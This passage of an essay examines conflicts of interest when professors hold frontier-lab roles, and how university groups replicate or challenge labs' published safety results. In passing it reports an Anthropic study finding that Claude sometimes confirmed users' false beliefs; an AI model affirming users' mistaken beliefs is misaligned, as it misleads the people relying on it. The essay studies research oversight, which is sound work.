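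The other part was about which questions researchers ask. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon told Axios that an academic might study how social media changes the way people think, while a company might ask whether people who post sad things use its product for longer. Etzioni said that an industrial laboratory is also accountable to the corporation. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who had joined Facebook that year, replied that researchers there set their own agendas and could publish results that made the company look bad. He also mentioned Facebook's computing power and data, and the time he saved by not applying for grants.

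Facebook (2018) compared its dual appointments to those of professors in medicine, law and business, who often practise as well as teach. The comparison is weaker for safety research, because a professor who studies the risks of an employer's models is more like a medical researcher who works for a drug company while testing its drugs.

LeCun also said, in an interview reported by GeekWire, that Facebook took only one or two people from each university, did not try to control ideas too tightly, and gave millions of dollars to the universities it worked with. A limit of two protects a large department's teaching but may do less for a small specialty. Grosse and Duvenaud, who had taken up AI safety together at Toronto, both worked for Anthropic in 2023 and 2024.

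Malik's point about publishing is harder to apply to frontier labs. Facebook's laboratory was fairly separate from its products, while Google DeepMind now develops Gemini. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's public research fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a news report that the company was holding papers back to protect its competitive position. Contracts can restrict professors too. In interviews for *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019), computer scientists described industry agreements that limited what they could disclose, and Aaronson signed such an agreement with OpenAI. Still, frontier labs do sometimes publish bad news about their own products, as Anthropic did with the study showing that Claude sometimes confirmed users' false beliefs.

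A lab can also pressure its staff after they have chosen a topic. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) describes Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020, and warns that companies may discourage research that conflicts with their commercial interests. A tenured professor who fell out with a lab would still have a university job, which is an advantage of dual affiliation over leaving academia. The professor's tenure doesn't protect a student who was hoping for a job at the same lab, though.

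*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* explains that, by one common definition, a professor who also works for a company has a conflict of interest even if it never affects a decision. Disclosure lets readers take the conflict into account but doesn't remove it.

Banning dual affiliation would remove only some of these conflicts, because professors have many other ties to companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) found 17 position papers on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science*, ten of which had an author who had at some point received money from a large technology company. In each group of computer science professors it examined, those with a known financial tie outnumbered those known to have none by at least five to one, though it could not classify roughly a third or more of the group.

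The critics who spoke to Axios preferred that companies pay for chairs, fellowships and grants at universities. This would keep professors on campus but might not keep lab priorities out, since OpenAI's grants came with a list of preferred topics.

The evidence on industry funding is mixed. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 study in which academics with industry funding published more and said the money let them pursue newer and more interesting subjects. It also cites research finding that corporate involvement in a leading AI ethics conference led to conflicts of interest in peer review. A company's money can therefore widen a professor's choice of topics while making it harder for the field to judge the company's work.

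In safety research, the warning from Recht and his co-authors seems most persuasive when a professor works for a lab and a university at the same time, supervises students on the lab's topics and can help them get jobs there. It applies less to a professor who takes leave for up to two years and can then criticize the lab without risking a salary. Aaronson, for example, has publicly described OpenAI's commercial reasons for not using his watermark.

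### Checking the labs' published results

The head teaching fellow of Barak's course wanted academics to test how robust published safety results are, which would mean working on the same topics as the labs. Publication counts would make a university group that did this look as if it were mirroring the labs' priorities. If a lab published a paper on interpretability and an academic refuted it, both papers would count toward the same topic. Studies that sort papers only by subject therefore can't show whether universities accept the labs' claims.

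Three academic groups worked on topics that labs were also studying, but did not simply confirm what lab researchers had reported. Barak's students found that the introspection Anthropic had reported was fragile in a small model. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the Anthropic study's attribution method predicted the results of retraining poorly, and the Stanford watermarking group found bias in schemes like Aaronson's.

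A check can also support a result, as the training experiment by Evans and his co-authors did for the Anthropic study's finding on word order. The experiment was more informative than another set of influence scores would have been, because it used a different method.

University checks have limits, mostly because academics have smaller models. If a result from a frontier model does not appear in one with 8 billion parameters, the original claim may be wrong, or the effect may need a larger model. For example, a small-model version of the Anthropic influence study would probably have missed the study's main finding. Checks on small models are most useful when the original researchers claim that a result is general, or when they say what should happen at each size.

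Incentives are another limit. Barak's students preferred topics that the teaching fellow called "flashy", such as persona vectors, which represent character traits in a model's internal activity. Only about five of the final projects came from the long list of ideas he had prepared. Students who choose their own topics may test the results that already get the most attention and ignore others that matter just as much.

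Claims about products in everyday use are the hardest for outsiders to check. Only 0.8 percent of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4 percent used audits. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give outsiders different levels of access to records from high-risk uses. Approved academics could study limited samples with privacy protections, while accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements. Strauss and colleagues also want legal protection for companies that share data and for the researchers who examine it. With such access, a university could test Anthropic's figures on disempowerment in Claude's conversations without needing someone at the company to run the analysis.

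Professors with lab roles could tell colleagues which published results the labs rely on most, as far as their agreements allow. They are less suited to judging those results, because they would be assessing their employer. A department could ask researchers with no tie to the lab to check them, and Barak's student projects suggest that this would take modest resources for results that don't need a frontier model. The teaching fellow worried that AI coding tools might soon make replication too easy to be a good assignment. Easier replication would help the field, though, because a small university group could then check many more papers.
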